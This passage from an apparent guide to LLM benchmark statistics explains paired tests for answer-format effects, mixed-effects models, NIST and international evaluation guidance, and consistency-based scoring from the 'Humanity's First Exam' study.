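The 310 questions that were right in both formats and the 130 that were wrong in both say nothing about which format is better. The test therefore uses only the other 60. If format made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either side, like 60 tosses of a coin. One would expect 30 in each direction, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60}/2 \approx 3.9$. The observed 40 is 10 above that, so:

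$$z = \frac{40 - 20}{\sqrt{40 + 20}} \approx 2.58$$

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

A tester who had only the two percentages might treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The calculation would then be:

$$z = \frac{0.70 - 0.66}{\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{500}}} \approx 1.4$$

If the tester compares only total scores, chance would produce a difference this large about 17% of the time, so the tester would probably dismiss it. This method is weaker than the paired one, even with the same data, because it includes variation in difficulty between questions. That variation cannot explain the difference when both formats use the same questions. The 95% interval for the loss in accuracy is about 1 to 7 points with the paired method and −2 to 10 points with the unpaired one. When a benchmark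 publishes only total scores, readers can use only the weaker method.

As in the previous section's diagnostic sequence, a repeated freeform run would show how many of the 60 changes could be ordinary variation.

Comparing more formats raises the chance of finding a false difference. Five formats make ten pairs, so if all five were equally good, a 5% significance test would still find a difference in an average of 0.5 pairs per experiment. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a free program that reads a table in which each row lists a question, a condition and a score. The program widens the intervals to account for all the comparisons and marks conditions that are statistically tied.

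### Mixed models

The paired test compares two conditions at a time. A tester can analyse every question, format and repetition together with a generalised linear *mixed model*, which separates the effects of chosen conditions from variation among questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a guide to these models for AI benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

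The guide says that an accuracy score can estimate either *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, or *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions the designer might have written. The two estimates may be nearly equal, but generalised accuracy has a wider interval because another set of questions could be easier or harder. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

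One could extend the approach to answer formats with a model like this:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \mu + \alpha_f + b_i + d_{if}$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline for freeform answers, $\alpha_f$ is the average effect of format *f*, $b_i$ is how easy question *i* is, and $d_{if}$ is any extra effect of that format on that question. The tester estimates how widely $b_i$ and $d_{if}$ vary across questions, and repeated runs help separate $d_{if}$ from chance variation.

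The same format effect in log-odds can reduce accuracy substantially on a hard benchmark and only slightly on an easy one. Suppose that asking for JSON instead of freeform answers lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5. Accuracy would fall from 50% to 38% on a hard question, but only from 95% to 92% on an easy one.

The term $d_{if}$ addresses a problem with the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, which lacks this term. If $d_{if}$ varies widely across questions, the format hurts performance on some much more than others, and the average effect is a poor guide to the effect on any one question.

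Mixed-effects models can also show whether errors are consistent. In an example from NIST's summary, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. The models tended to get each question about small tables consistently right or wrong, but their results varied more between attempts at the same question about logical validity. An answer format could likewise make a language model less consistent without changing its average accuracy.

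Studies of other test conditions already use these methods. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) varied the modality and the use of search, repeated its runs, and gave each prompt its own baseline in the statistical model. The extra assumptions in such a model can fail, so it is sensible to report the paired counts too. Testing five formats can show how JSON compares with freeform on these questions, but five are too few to support claims about untested formats or formats in general.

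### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of broader advice, NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comment until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out prompt format, even though changes in format can shift results randomly or systematically. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which testers vary such settings. It adds together two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's outputs and the choice of questions. A standard error built from these two would not include the effect of format, so a narrow interval around a score from one template could be misleading.

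The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend repeated runs, systematic changes to prompts, and measurement of stated confidence, which they said the draft did not cover. They also warned that wrong answer keys distort calibration. A model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Strict parsers can have the same effect when they reject a right answer because it is in a code fence.

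In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its advice for independent evaluators. The network is made up of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* cites the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, which suggests that NIST had not finished the final version by then.

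The network's main rule is that evaluators should always grade every model by the same criteria, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on their goal. If they want to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for it is little help. They may therefore adjust the formatting to suit each model, as long as they do so on questions not used for the final result. The network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result.

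This split prevents overfitting but leaves few questions for measuring small effects. If a designer kept 125 of the 500 questions in the worked example, they would expect about 10 losses and 5 gains, and *z* would fall from 2.58 to 1.3. The guidance acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

On answer extraction, the network recommends checking automated graders against human judgements, saving the prompt templates and scoring settings, and reviewing failed responses for formatting errors. It does not discuss format enforcement or set a minimum parse rate. Designers who follow its advice still need to report the parse rate and, if they compare the probabilities of options, the option mass.

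### Consistency as part of the score

Averages over formats or repeated runs can hide how often a model's answers change. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) make consistency part of the score in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 text and image questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. They gave each question six times to each of 18 models.

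A question counts as reliably solved if four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all right. With *c* right answers out of six, the probability is:

$$\text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A question's score is the share of all possible sets of four attempts, drawn from six, in which every answer is right. One mistake in six attempts leaves ordinary accuracy at 83% but lowers this score to 5/15, or 33%. The score for a group is the product of its four questions' scores, so it estimates the chance of 16 right answers in a row, four per question.

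The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. Their group scores averaged only 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter group score also separates models more. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on groups.

Some of that drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would manage this only about 61% of the time. The five best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model always got wrong and half to questions it sometimes got right.

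Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so the absolute scores do not represent easy questions in general. The four versions of each question differed in details such as names, clause order and images, but not in the required answer format. A designer could apply the same score to formats by using freeform, one-word, lettered and JSON versions of each question instead. This would suit a product that has to answer reliably in all four formats, but it would be too strict as a measure of knowledge, for the reasons discussed in the previous section.

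Kelly and colleagues used a model to compare each response with a reference answer, following written rules about matters such as units and how to express a choice. Another model audited the failures and flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. They also separated wrong answers, which made up 95% of failures, from refusals, responses that reached the token limit and software errors. Counting all these non-answers as correct changed the ranking of only three neighbouring pairs of models.

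### Choosing a strategy for a purpose

When a benchmark compares models, every model should face the same questions and the same grader. A benchmark meant to predict how models will do in one product should use that product's format. For a general ranking, a small set of common formats is safer than one template, and the designer should report each model's score in every format as well as the average. To compare models at their best, the designer can choose a format for each model, but should make that choice using only questions that do not count towards the result.

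It takes more data to show that format changes the gap between two models than to show that it affects one model. In the worked example, the 4-point loss has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If a second model's loss has an independent error of the same size, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of 2.2 points. The losses would have to differ by more than 4 points to be clearly distinguishable, so a benchmark of 500 questions is too small to detect small changes in ranking.

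When a benchmark is meant to estimate what a model knows, free-form answers with room to reason, graded against a list of accepted answers, interfere least with the model's recall of facts it has learned. A multiple-choice version of the same questions can then measure recognition, but the designer should report that score separately, because an average of the two measures neither recall nor recognition. A fixed one-word or JSON template is a poor choice here unless the designer has shown, on the same questions, that it reduces accuracy only slightly.

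A confidence threshold that works under one prompt may fail under another, so the designer should test only the exact setup that the product will use and record that setup with a checklist such as Kim and Kang's. The designer should choose the threshold using one set of questions and measure the reported error rate on another.

The second set has to be large enough to show that the error rate is within the promised limit. Suppose a developer wants no more than 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. If 100 answers in the second set pass the threshold and 6 of them are wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so the rate could still be too high. If 300 answers pass and 18 are wrong, the observed rate is still 6%, but the interval is about 4% to 9%, which is below the limit.
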